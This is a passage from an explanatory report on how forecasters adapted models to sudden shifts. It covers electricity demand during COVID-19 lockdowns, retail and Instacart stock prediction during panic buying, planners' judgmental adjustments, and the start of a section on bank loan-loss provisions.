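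The filter corrects more of the forecast error when the multipliers are more uncertain. In an invented example with one multiplier, the old formula predicts 60 GW, actual demand is 51 GW, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 GW. If the multiplier is uncertain by 1%, or 0.6 GW, the filter corrects 0.6² / (0.6² + 1²) = 26% of the error, and the next day's forecast is 57.6 GW. If the multiplier is uncertain by 10%, or 6 GW, the filter corrects 6² / (6² + 1²) = 97% of the error, and the next day's forecast is 51.2 GW.

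Normally, P grows each day by an amount Q, which represents how much the multipliers tend to drift. Obst and colleagues chose Q to fit the years before the pandemic, when demand had changed slowly, so the filter could not adapt fast enough for a lockdown. They therefore set Q to a far larger value once, at the start of the lockdown, and then returned it to normal. This gave the filter the date of the change but not its size or direction, which it estimated from the following days' demand. The adjustment reduced the error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%. In another version of the filter, which assumed no drift in normal times, it reduced the error from 4.81% to 2.79%.

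Fine-tuning changes the model more thoroughly. It adjusts all the coefficients β inside the model, including those that determine the shapes of the curves. The method begins with the old coefficients and computes the sum of squared errors L(β) on the lockdown days so far. It then takes small steps in the direction that reduces this sum fastest:

β ← β − α ∇L(β), repeated K times.

The researchers used a small step size α and between 50 and 100 steps. Stopping early keeps the model close to what it learned from eight years of data, because too many steps would make it overfit to a handful of days.

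The changes were in the coefficients on past demand. The weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for Saturdays. In a normal week, demand jumps from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday, and the model's earlier coefficients reflected both patterns. During the lockdown all days were similar, so neither pattern held. An engineer could read this directly from the coefficients, which is one advantage of a simple additive model.

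Both methods cut the first month's error by more than 40%. Simply giving recent days more weight, a gentler form of shortening the training window, reduced it only to 3.94%.

### Borrowing a correction from Italy

Neither method helps on the first morning of a lockdown, when there are no errors to learn from. But Italy had locked down on March 9, about a week before France. Obst and colleagues dated the French lockdown from March 16, the day before the order took effect, because they found that behavior had already changed that day. They assumed that people in both countries would respond to a stay-at-home order in similar ways.

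They built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on data from February 28 onward, and recorded how much each coefficient had changed. They then added the changes to the French model:

β(France, corrected) = β(France, old) + ρ × [β(Italy, fine-tuned) − β(Italy, old)].

The factor ρ is the ratio of annual French to annual Italian demand, and accounts for the different sizes of the two systems.

On March 16 and 17, the Italian correction reduced the root mean squared error, a measure that penalizes large misses more heavily, from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts (MW). The Kalman filter with the lockdown date had an error of 2,674 MW on those days, because it had hardly any French data.

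The Italian correction's advantage lasted only a matter of days. Over the first month, it was on average only slightly better than no correction, and after mid-April it nearly doubled the original model's error. Italian demand had begun to recover faster than French demand, so a correction based on Italy no longer suited France. Adding French fine-tuning solved this problem, but the combination was about as accurate as fine-tuning alone. A forecaster who used the Italian data would have needed a plan for phasing them out.

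### Treating every day as a Saturday

French electricity demand during the lockdown followed the daily curve of an ordinary Saturday, at a lower level than on a working day, and this pattern was easy to see on a chart. Obst and colleagues, partly following another researcher's work, used it to forecast demand by running the original model as if every day were Saturday.

Replacing the original model with this one would have been a mistake. Its error in the first month was 6.09%, compared with 4.83% for the original. It consistently predicted too little demand, probably because of how its formula uses the previous day's demand. To forecast a real Saturday, the model lowers Friday's demand, because demand is normally higher on Fridays. To forecast a Wednesday in lockdown, it lowers Tuesday's demand in the same way, although Tuesday's demand was already as low as a Saturday's.

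The researchers did not use it as a replacement. They added it to a weighted average of 11 other forecasts, which included the methods above and several simpler ones:

combined forecast = p₁ × forecast₁ + p₂ × forecast₂ + … + p₁₂ × forecast₁₂.

An algorithm updates the weights p from past results. Without the Saturday model, the combination had an error of 3.01% in the first month, worse than the best single method. Adding the Saturday model reduced the error to 2.54%, the lowest of any method in the study.

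A bad forecast can improve an average because errors in opposite directions cancel. In this invented example, actual demand is 50 GW:

| | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model | 53 GW | +6% |
| Saturday model | 46 GW | −8% |
| 60% adaptive, 40% Saturday | 50.2 GW | +0.4% |

At the start of the lockdown, the other models tended to overestimate demand. A weighted average always lies between its highest and lowest components, so if every forecast is too high, the average will be too high whatever the weights. The Saturday model was useful because it underestimated demand.

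This also explains how a model that forecasts poorly on its own can receive a large weight. The algorithm increases a forecast's weight if doing so would have improved the combination. When the combined forecast is 53 GW and demand is 50 GW, moving a tenth of the weight to a forecast of 46 GW brings the combination to 52.3 GW. Moving it to a forecast of 54 GW would make the combination worse, even though both forecasts are off by 4 GW.

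The Saturday model entered the combination on March 16 with a twelfth of the weight and soon had much more. Its weight shrank as the adaptive methods improved. From mid-April to early June, the combination's error was slightly higher with the Saturday model (1.49%) than without it (1.44%). If the adaptive model in the example had learned to predict 50 GW correctly, putting even 10% of the weight on the Saturday model would lower the combined forecast to 49.6 GW.

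People noticed the resemblance to Saturdays, which was hard to discover from the model's inputs, and decided when to introduce it. The algorithm then estimated from the results how good the analogy was and when it had stopped being useful, so people did not have to judge either. An analyst who acted on the same idea by replacing the model's forecast with the Saturday forecast would have made the forecasts less accurate.

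Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, tried a related idea in New York State. They trained three neural networks only on weekends from before the stay-at-home order of March 22, 2020, and tested them on the ten weeks after it. Compared with training on the full record, this reduced the error most for the network that had started with the largest error, from 5.32% to 3.85%. The errors of the other two fell from 4.48% to 4.04% and from 4.85% to 4.13%. Although the researchers had discarded most of the training data, weekends alone were evidently more useful than the full record for forecasting demand during New York's lockdown.

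### From hindsight to live forecasts

The French study was retrospective. The researchers chose their methods with data up to June 7 available, and they could see that lockdown days resembled Saturdays before they tested a model based on that resemblance. They also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so that others could reproduce the results with public data. This is fair for comparing methods, but live forecasts of demand have to rely on weather forecasts, so all the error figures are probably too low for live use. The comparison also leaves out the forecasts that EDF's experts corrected by hand, so it doesn't show whether the new methods were better than the experts.

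In a competition the following winter, entrants forecast hourly demand from January 18 to February 16, 2021, in an undisclosed location with an average load of 1.1 GW. Each forecast covered the next day, and the organizers released the true values only after receiving it. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry, which combined Kalman filters and other models in a weighted average. Its mean error was 10.84 MW, about 1% of the average load.

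Adaptation again reduced the error during the competition, from 22.8 MW for a linear model trained on data from before 2020 to 11.2 MW for the best Kalman version of the same model. A newer filter had an error of 11.5 MW. It also estimates how fast conditions are changing, so nobody needs to supply the date of a break. An automatic procedure selected 18 of 72 candidate forecasts based on their results in the month before the competition, and one of the 18 came from a version of the Saturday model.

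De Vilmarest and Goude also kept changing the combination by hand. On February 1 they added two methods to the average, and two days later they removed one of them because it had made the forecasts worse. On February 8 they abandoned the average for a day and used the single model that had done best in the previous week. They later calculated that if they had kept their first combination throughout, the error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW, and concluded that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness".

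The loss was only 3%, and the entrants won anyway, but it fits Meehl's findings about experts who depart from a formula. The entrants did not know the location and could not use outside data, so they had almost no private information. They made most of their changes in response to a few days of good or bad results, which the algorithm was already taking into account. The exception came when they noticed that demand on February 5 had been unusually low for three years in a row, guessed that it might be a holiday, and reduced their midday forecast by about 3.8%. A week later they also adjusted the recorded demand for that day so that it would not distort forecasts based on demand a week earlier. They did not report how much these two corrections helped.

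### Grid operators in the United States

American grid operators had to make such decisions without knowing how the spring would turn out. In April 2020, Tomich interviewed forecasters at MISO, which runs the grid from the Gulf Coast to Canada, and at PJM, which covers the District of Columbia and 13 states in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Neither operator had seen any threat to reliability, but both acknowledged that their forecast errors had grown. The morning peak had moved from about 8 a.m. to nearly lunchtime, and the level of demand kept changing. Blagoy Borissov, MISO's forecasting manager, said his team was trying to find out when demand would change, by how much, and why.

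One difficulty was that operators could see only total demand. Chris Pilong of PJM explained that when people moved from offices to their homes, "all we see is the net difference". In the French figures, a large fall in business use and a small rise in household use would likewise have appeared as a single moderate decline. Knowing only the total makes it harder to predict what will happen when offices reopen.

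Forecasters also looked for analogies, comparing weekdays in lockdown to weekends, holidays and snow days. Rob Allerman, whose company Enverus sells forecasts, thought there were no good ones. The French results suggest that he was right if an analogy is used as the whole forecast, but that even a poor one can be worth including in an average.

Allerman's own models adjusted automatically to their recent errors. If demand at 8 a.m. was 45,000 MW instead of the expected 50,000, the model lowered its next forecast somewhat, and lowered it again if demand fell short the next day. Such a method lags behind a steady trend, so its forecasts are too high while demand is falling and too low while it recovers. J.T. Smith, who directed operations planning at MISO, said that "on the way down, we've been overforecasting", and worried about under-forecasting during the recovery. That would be more serious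 because it could leave the grid short of power, and the recovery might coincide with the start of the air-conditioning season. Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute expected demand to return more slowly than it had fallen, which would give the models more time to adjust.

Operators also needed to know how much of the fall in demand was due to the pandemic and how much to mild weather. New England's grid operator found an answer in a deliberately outdated model. Its forecasters normally use nearly a dozen models and keep supplying all of them with new data. ISO New England's *ISO-NE produces weekly analysis of estimated impact of COVID-19 on consumer demand* describes how they stopped updating one of them when the restrictions began. They then gave this model the actual weather for each day and asked what demand would have been without a pandemic. The operator called the result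 a "backcast":

estimated pandemic effect = actual demand − backcast.

Suppose a forecast from the day before predicted 13.5 GW, a backcast using the actual weather gives 13.0 GW, and demand is 12.5 GW. Demand is then 1 GW below the forecast. The weather accounts for half of that gap and the pandemic for the other 0.5 GW, or about 4% of demand. ISO New England's actual estimates ranged from 3% to 5%. On any single day, the backcast's error could be about as large as the pandemic's effect, so weekly averages are more reliable than daily figures.

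T&D World's *New York ISO Sees COVID-19 Demand Drops of up to 18%* (2020) reports the grid operator's estimates for New York City. On weekdays between March 30 and April 3, demand was almost 18% below typical levels at 7 and 8 a.m., but as little as 2% below at other times. A single percentage correction for the whole day would therefore have been badly wrong at some hours. EDF's researchers avoided this problem by fitting a separate model to each half hour.

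### Recovery, and why dates were not enough

In France, day-ahead forecasts could have recovered within about a month. From mid-April, the best combination in the EDF study had an error of 1.44%, close to the 1.28% that the researchers' combination had achieved before the lockdown. The original model's error also fell, to 3.12%, but was still more than twice its pre-lockdown level. Progress was less steady in New York, where Wang and Wang found that errors rose sharply about seven weeks after the stay-at-home order, when they added the latest week's data to the training set and forecast the next week. They did not establish why, but the result suggests that training on the newest data can also make forecasts worse.

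The problem Smith had feared did appear in longer-range forecasts. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, tested forecasts of up to a year for 24 European countries. Their model tracks a slowly changing level of demand, which reflects the economy and similar influences, and assumes the latest level will persist. Forecasts made in the spring of 2020 therefore extended the lockdown's low demand over much of the following year. But demand rebounded soon after the restrictions ended, and in France it almost returned to its earlier level.

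The researchers then gave the model the dates of all lockdowns, including those still in the future at the time of the forecast. They called this version an "oracle" because no real forecaster could have had all those dates. The table shows average errors over all their test forecasts, not only those from 2020.

| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a persistent level | 3.76 GW | 2.32 GW |
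| Same model with lockdown dates | 3.60 GW | 2.29 GW |
| Model that ignores changes in level | 3.53 GW | 2.40 GW |

Including the lockdown dates improved the forecasts slightly in both countries. In France, however, the model given perfect information about the lockdowns was still less accurate than one that did not track the level of demand.

A likely reason is that the model treated a lockdown as either on or off, with the same effect each time, which it estimated at 5.6 GW for France. But the second French lockdown, in November 2020, was less strict than the first. The grid operator RTE (2021) reported that weather-corrected demand that month was 42.1 terawatt-hours, only 2.5% less than a year earlier. The difference averages about 1.5 GW, and part of it was left over from the spring. The 5.6 GW and 1.5 GW figures are not strictly comparable, because Zimmermann and Ziel estimated the level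 of demand from working hours on weekdays. A planner who knew about the November lockdown in advance but assumed a repeat of March would have forecast far too little demand.

The date was much more useful in the EDF study because Obst and colleagues used it to make the filter learn faster from the next few days' demand, so they did not have to assume how large the effect would be. That works for forecasting tomorrow's demand but not next winter's, since the days the filter would learn from have not happened yet.

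In the winter of 2022–23, French consumers cut their electricity use after energy prices rose and the government appealed for voluntary savings. Unlike the lockdown, this change had no official start date. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, found that demand from October 10 to the end of February was 10.6% lower than temperature and the calendar would predict. When they searched the years from 2018 to 2023 for abrupt changes, this episode and the first lockdown were the two largest. In their tests, the ordinary additive model had an error of 3.5%. A Kalman filter that adapted continuously, without a specified break date, reduced the error to 1.9%.

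They also supplied the missing factor more directly, by using data from the mobile network operator Orange to build an index of how many people were at work. Adding the index lowered the error of the ordinary model from 3.5% to 3.3% and that of the Kalman version from 1.9% to 1.7%, so adaptation reduced the error more than the new input did. The index's relation to demand was also the same on holidays as on regular days, which suggests that it measures something closer to the cause than the calendar does.

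Data about the pandemic do not necessarily help forecast electricity demand. When Wang and Wang gave their three networks daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, the errors ranged from 5.38% to 8.05%, compared with 4.04% to 4.26% when they used weather data instead. Electricity demand depends on how people respond to the epidemic, and that response changed from month to month in ways that case counts do not measure.

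## Stocking groceries and shops during panic buying

A shop needs a forecast for every product on its shelves, whereas a grid operator can work from one total for a whole region. Many products sell only a few units a day, so a real change in demand is hard to distinguish from random variation. Retailers and manufacturers employ demand planners, who review a computer's sales forecasts and change those they think are wrong. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of these adjustments with actual sales.

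### What changed in the spring of 2020

In less than a week at the end of February 2020, products related to COVID-19 took over the top ten searches on Amazon in several countries, displacing phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. Heaven (2020) traced the change in *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models*, a report for MIT Technology Review, using data from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising. In mid-April, the top ten search terms on Amazon's American site were all for masks, paper goods, or cleaning and sanitizing products.

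An Indian company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers managed its inventory with an automated system, whose predictions failed when bulk orders arrived. Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, told Heaven that the training data had contained no such spike in orders. Pactera Edge also said that "automation is in tailspin", but the firm earns money from fixing such systems and had reason to emphasize the damage.

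In online advertising, automated bidders compete for space when a web page loads, and each bids according to how likely the viewer is to buy. Rael Cline, Nozzle's chief executive, said that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether someone who clicked on an ad would buy. A bidding model without that input was missing a decisive factor. Nozzle discussed with its customers how to take delivery times into account. A seller who couldn't deliver faster than a competitor might decide not to outbid them, while one who knew that the competitor had run out of stock could bid low and still hope to win.

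Amazon seems to have changed its own algorithms too. It normally favors sellers who store their goods in its warehouses, but Cline, an outsider, inferred that it had started promoting sellers who handled their own deliveries, which took pressure off the warehouses. If he was right, Amazon's change also caused a distribution shift for the sellers' advertising models, which had learned from the old rankings.

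Featurespace, which uses machine learning to detect credit card fraud, reported much less trouble. Its founder, David Excell, said people still shopped on Amazon and subscribed to Netflix, but had stopped buying expensive items and spending in new places, the behaviors most likely to look suspicious. He called the change "a contraction of their old habits". This was a mild covariate shift, since most of the remaining purchases resembled those in the model's training data.

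The exception was a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. These were mid-priced and unusual for the buyers, so a fraud model might have flagged them. The company's engineers made a manual adjustment, which they could do because they knew of a harmless explanation that was not in the card data. However, Excell gave no error rates, and a cardholder may take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, so some of the model's mistakes may still have been undetected in May 2020.

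### Instacart's ten-day training window

Instacart delivers groceries that its workers pick from the shelves of ordinary shops. Its model predicts whether a shop will have an item, and when the chance is low, the app suggests that the customer name a replacement. Workers mark each item as found or not found, and the model is trained on these records. Because the results arrive within hours, Instacart could see almost at once that the model was failing and start retraining it.

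Instacart's measure of accuracy fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, according to Vanian's Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). People who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were now clearing the shelves of it, along with wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese. The same item was now much less likely to be in stock at the same shop, an example of concept drift.

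Instacart had been training the model on several weeks of data. It cut this to at most ten days, and its machine learning director, Sharath Rao, described the choice as a tradeoff between the volume of data and its freshness. Simple averages show how the tradeoff works. Suppose the true rate at which workers find an item changes abruptly from one level to another. After d days, an average over the last n days (with d no larger than n) equals

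(1 − d/n) × old rate + (d/n) × new rate.

A week after the change, a 28-day average has moved 7/28 = 25% of the way from the old rate to the new one, and a ten-day average has moved 7/10 = 70%. The shorter average is also noisier. If chance variation gives a single day's rate a standard deviation of σ, the average over n days has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The next table shows a hypothetical item that workers found 90% of the time before the change and 50% after it, with σ equal to 20 percentage points.

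| One week after the change | 28-day average | Ten-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate (true rate 50%) | 80% | 62% |
| Error from old data | 30 points | 12 points |
| Random error | 3.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Typical total error | 30.2 points | 13.6 points |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. In this example, dropping the old data sooner reduces the error far more than the extra noise increases it. In a stable month, old data adds no error, and the ten-day average is worse because its random error is about 1.7 times as large. With the same σ, a week after a change, the ten-day average is better only if the true rate has moved by more than about 7 points.

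Someone who knows when the change happened can do better than either window by averaging only the days since then. After one week, this average has no error from old data and a random error of 20/√7 = 7.6 points, which shrinks as more days are added. EDF's researchers used the same kind of knowledge when they gave their filter the starting date of the lockdown. In shops the starting date is less clear, because an item may sell out in one town a week before it does in another.

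Instacart's model was more complicated than an average, but the same arithmetic determines how much of its training data came from before the change. Growth in orders would have reduced that share. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reported a 500% increase in order volume over the previous year. If daily orders only double when conditions change, the seven new days make up 40% of the examples in a 28-day window and 82% of those in a ten-day window. Each day also contains more examples, which makes a short window less noisy.

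A ten-day window contains three days of the week twice and the other four once, so if Saturdays are unusual, the average shifts slightly depending on whether the window includes one Saturday or two. Windows of 7 or 14 days avoid this problem.

At the same time, the engineers began recalculating their predictions for hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three hours. This cut the average age of a prediction from an hour and a half to half an hour, although it would not by itself have corrected what the model had learned. They also retuned the settings that control how the model learns.

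By June, the accuracy measure had recovered to about 85%, regaining 24 of the 32 points it had lost. Vanian does not say how much each change contributed. Some of the recovery may not have been due to the engineers' changes, since the worst of the stockpiling was probably over and a well-stocked shop is easier to predict. Conditions were still unsettled in the week before the article appeared, when protests over the death of George Floyd affected which shops were open and how full their shelves were.

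Years of stable data are still useful for an item that a shop sells once a week, because ten days of reports on it may contain only one or two observations. Instacart later described a rebuilt model with three separate components, one of which estimates an item's typical availability from 7 to 180 days of history, partly to deal with such sparse data. Separate components let a company use a different length of history for each.

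### Averaging a planner's forecast with an algorithm's

Shortening the window works only after new sales have come in. A planner may know earlier that demand is about to change, for example because a supplier has closed a factory or the government has announced a lockdown. One way to use this knowledge is to average the planner's forecast h with the algorithm's forecast a:

combined forecast = w × h + (1 − w) × a,

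where w is the weight on the planner. If neither forecast is biased and their errors are independent, with variances σₕ² for the planner and σₐ² for the algorithm, the combined forecast has an error variance of

w² σₕ² + (1 − w)² σₐ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimizes the error:

w = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σₕ²).

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the planner's 20. The best weight on the planner's forecast is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 8.9 units. As with EDF's Saturday model, averaging in a less accurate forecast improves the result.

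This benefit depends on the errors being independent. Planners usually see the algorithm's forecast and the same sales history, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

w = (σₐ² − ρσₐσₕ) / (σₐ² + σₕ² − 2ρσₐσₕ).

With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the planner's forecast should receive a weight of (100 − 100)/(500 − 200) = 0.

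A weight that is right on average can still be wrong for individual products. EDF's researchers updated their weights as results came in, but a planner's knowledge may matter for one product and not for another on the same day. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that each of a shop's products will sell 100 units in an ordinary week. One product in five is on promotion and will sell 200, but the algorithm has no data on promotions. The planner knows about the promotions but is careless, and is equally likely to forecast 20 units too many or 20 too few for any product.

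| Average error in units | Ordinary products (80%) | Promoted products (20%) | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Planner alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal average of the two | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| Planner for promoted products, algorithm for the rest | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Averaging the two forecasts equally barely improves on either one. The best fixed weighting, with five-sixths on the planner's forecast, reduces the error only to 16.7 units because it gives the planner too much influence over ordinary products and the algorithm too much over promoted ones. Choosing for each product the forecast based on the relevant information reduces the error to 4 units.

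Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people use something like a fixed weight anyway. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, they call this habit naïve advice weighting and describe an online experiment in which participants were shown an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's in the same proportion whether or not they had valuable private information, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't.

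In a second experiment, participants learned which inputs the algorithm used but not its formula, and their prediction error fell by 25%. A planner who knows that an algorithm uses prices and seasons, but not promotions, has a better idea of when to depart from it. The experiment offers some support for Hollister's 2020 advice that organizations ask an expert which factors are missing from a model. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to deviate from the algorithm only based on their private information, which reduced the error by 34%. The participants worked on a laboratory-style task, so the percentages may not carry over to a planner with thousands of products and a deadline.

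### Asking only for the adjustment

A company can also ask the planner how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only the planner has, rather than asking how many units will sell. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* and call the answer the private information adjustment.

The advantage arises because people are inconsistent. A planner who forecasts total sales has to judge the ordinary facts, such as last month's sales, as well as the special ones, and makes some random error on both. The algorithm already handles the ordinary facts without that random error, so the company gains nothing by having the planner judge them too.

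A simplified calculation makes this precise. Let V be the true effect of the private information, with variance v across products. Let s₁ be the variance of the planner's random error in judging public information, and s₂ the variance of the error in judging private information. A company that receives a direct forecast can subtract the algorithm's forecast from it, which leaves V plus both errors. If it asks for the adjustment, it receives V plus only the second error. In both cases it should scale the answer down to allow for the noise, and the smallest error variance it can achieve is

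v × s / (v + s),

where s = s₁ + s₂ for the direct forecast and s = s₂ for the adjustment.

Suppose the private effect has a standard deviation of 20 units, and the planner's errors on public and private information have standard deviations of 20 and 10. The remaining error then has a standard deviation of 14.9 units with the planner's direct forecast, 8.9 with the planner's adjustment, and 20 with no input from the planner. If the error on private information rises to 40, the first two figures become 18.3 and 17.9, so asking for an adjustment instead of a direct forecast hardly helps.

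Ibrahim and colleagues proved the same pattern in their own models. The benefit of asking for the adjustment grows as people use public information less consistently, shrinks as they use private information less consistently, and disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk supported these predictions.

The second part of the pattern matters more in a crisis. A planner who has run the same promotion ten times can estimate its effect fairly well. In March 2020, planners knew a lockdown was coming, but nobody had sales records from an earlier one, so their estimates of its effect would have been noisy however a company phrased the question.

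### How planners adjust forecasts in practice

Planners in real companies have better information than the participants in these experiments, but they also face pressure from bosses and sales targets. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the computer's original forecast, the planners' final version and the actual sales for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

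An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes the four companies. Three were manufacturers of drugs, food and household products, which made monthly forecasts and adjusted between 61% and 92% of them. The fourth was a retailer that made weekly forecasts and adjusted about 10%. In each company, planners met colleagues from departments such as marketing and sales to agree on a final figure, using promotional plans, weather forecasts and customer information. The table shows the median error of the adjusted forecasts as a percentage of actual sales.

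| | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the original had been too low slightly less than half the time. After their changes, these forecasts were typically 39% above actual sales. When planners lowered a forecast, it had typically been 22% too high, and they removed nearly all of that bias.

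The manufacturers' upward adjustments look better by median error than by mean error. A typical upward adjustment made the forecast slightly more accurate, but a minority of bad ones added more error than all the others removed. As a result, the adjustments raised the mean error of these forecasts from 29.1% to 39.6%, even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme cases.

An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse. If the computer predicts 100 units and the shop sells 120, any final forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, but one of 150 is not. Such an adjustment reduces the error only if it is less than twice the size needed. About a third of upward adjustments in both groups overshot actual sales, though not all by enough to make the forecast worse. Adjustments that were too small nearly always helped, since they moved the forecast closer to actual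 sales.

Fildes and colleagues think large adjustments did better because planners make them only when they trust their information. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Smaller changes may not have been based on any special information. Fildes and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation and changed forecasts to match, even when a display showed them that this was costing them money. These findings support Grove and Meehl's advice to set a high threshold for overriding a formula.

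The researchers attribute the upward bias mainly to optimism, but planners may also have reasons to want a high forecast. Running out of a product can cost a company more than having too much of it, and sales and marketing staff may want forecasts to show confidence in their promotions. In an earlier study by Fildes, 92% of forecasters at a multinational company thought organizational politics influenced their forecasts. Even a deliberate bias tends to raise costs, because the systems that reorder stock are designed for unbiased forecasts.

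These data come from ordinary trading between 2003 and 2005, so applying them to panic buying takes some guesswork. Empty shelves are stronger evidence of high demand than a manager's hopes for a sales promotion, so planners who raised their forecasts for toilet paper in March 2020 were very likely right about the direction. The greater risk was misjudging the size and duration of the increase. A household that has filled a cupboard with toilet paper won't need more for some time, so a forecast that treats the stockpiling as a lasting rise in consumption will be far too high a few weeks later.

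### Merchants' overrides and profit

More accurate forecasts help a retailer only if they lead to better decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha studied decisions directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. They worked with a retailer of replacement car parts that had more than 2,800 stores. A software tool recommended which products to remove from which stores, and the company's merchants could override it and keep a product on the shelf.

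For each of about 4,400 products, the experiment randomly assigned about 15% of stores to follow the tool's recommendation and the rest to follow the merchant's decision. Merchants choose which recommendations to override, so without random assignment, comparing the products they kept with those they dropped would mix the effect of the override with differences between the products.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining ones. This fits the idea that people help where past data are a poor guide. A part for a recent car model may have sold little so far, but a merchant knows that more of these cars will need repairs as they age. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, its sales records already contain most of what the merchant knows.

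*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar division in data from another large retailer. Managers could improve forecasts by overriding the model when it had little history to learn from or when conditions were very uncertain. Their overrides did harm when they were responding to pressure from others or to badly designed incentives. Both studies suggest that a retailer should restrict overrides to particular kinds of products and situations instead of allowing or forbidding them everywhere.

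### Tariffs and newer forecasting systems

The American tariff changes of 2025 gave retailers another reason to doubt their models. Tariffs, unlike the pandemic, have official rates and starting dates, but the government changed them repeatedly, and retailers could not know how customers would respond to the resulting prices. In Tech Brew's *When it comes to tariffs, AI predictions can only get retailers so far* (2025), Kurt Muehmel of the software company Dataiku said that its clients exposed to tariffs were focused less on predicting the future, "because you can't right now", than on helping their pricing and forecasting teams react as fast as possible. An investor in the same article thought that some historical data remained useful in any conditions, provided there was enough of it. These are impressions from people who sell or finance such tools, without measurements of whether faster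 reactions improved forecasts.

Reacting quickly can cause mistakes, and managers may be especially prone to do so when the forecast comes from AI. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes a study by McKinley, Brau and colleagues that combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers responded mainly to how well the system performed, but when it performed poorly, they made larger adjustments to an AI system's forecasts than to a traditional system's.

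Whether a larger adjustment is appropriate depends on why the forecast failed. A strong reaction is right after a real change in demand, such as at the start of a lockdown, but it adds error after an ordinary unlucky week. Knowing that the forecast came from an AI does little to help planners tell which has happened. A company could help them by showing the latest error next to the normal range of errors for that product.

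Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do part of the planner's work. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares combinations of people, language models and conventional inventory algorithms. The language models improved on the algorithms by detecting changes in demand and disruptions in supply, and by using general knowledge of when products sell. In a classroom experiment, people then improved on the language models' recommendations.

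Participants often departed from the recommended order immediately after a spike in demand, which the study interprets as a response to information the language model had not fully used. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer, when sales fall, and more as autumn approached and sales rose. This information was not strictly private, since the language model could also have used the seasonal pattern in blazer sales. Participants seem to have gained an advantage by giving more weight to facts that were available to both. In Meehl's cases, by contrast, people who weighed the same facts as a formula usually did worse. It is unclear whether people will keep this advantage as language models improve.

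Another 2026 paper, *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, has a language model adjust a statistical forecast. The model can revise the forecast only through a limited set of actions, each of which needs supporting evidence. The paper presents this partly as a response to the biased, exaggerated and undocumented changes that earlier researchers found among human planners. Companies could similarly require human planners to record a reason for every adjustment, then check after a few months which reasons had led to better forecasts and stop accepting the others.

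## Bank provisions for loan losses

Banks made many adjustments to their forecasts of loan losses in 2020, when lockdowns and government support broke the usual link between the economy and loan defaults. A bank may wait years to learn whether an adjustment was right, while a retailer can check a planner's adjustment against sales within weeks. In the meantime, the bank's adjustment changes the profit it reports.

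### How banks calculate an expected loss

A provision is an amount that a bank deducts from its profit to cover loans it may not recover in full. Under an older accounting standard, IAS 39, banks provided only for losses they had already incurred. IFRS 9, which replaced it in 2018, also makes them provide for losses they expect in the future, as *A dimension reduction approach for loss valuation in credit risk modelling* (2024) explains. The basic formula is

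expected credit loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default.

Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank would not recover, and exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at the time of default. Suppose a company that owes €100,000 has a 2% chance of defaulting in the next year, and the bank would lose 40% of the debt if it did. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × €100,000 = €800.

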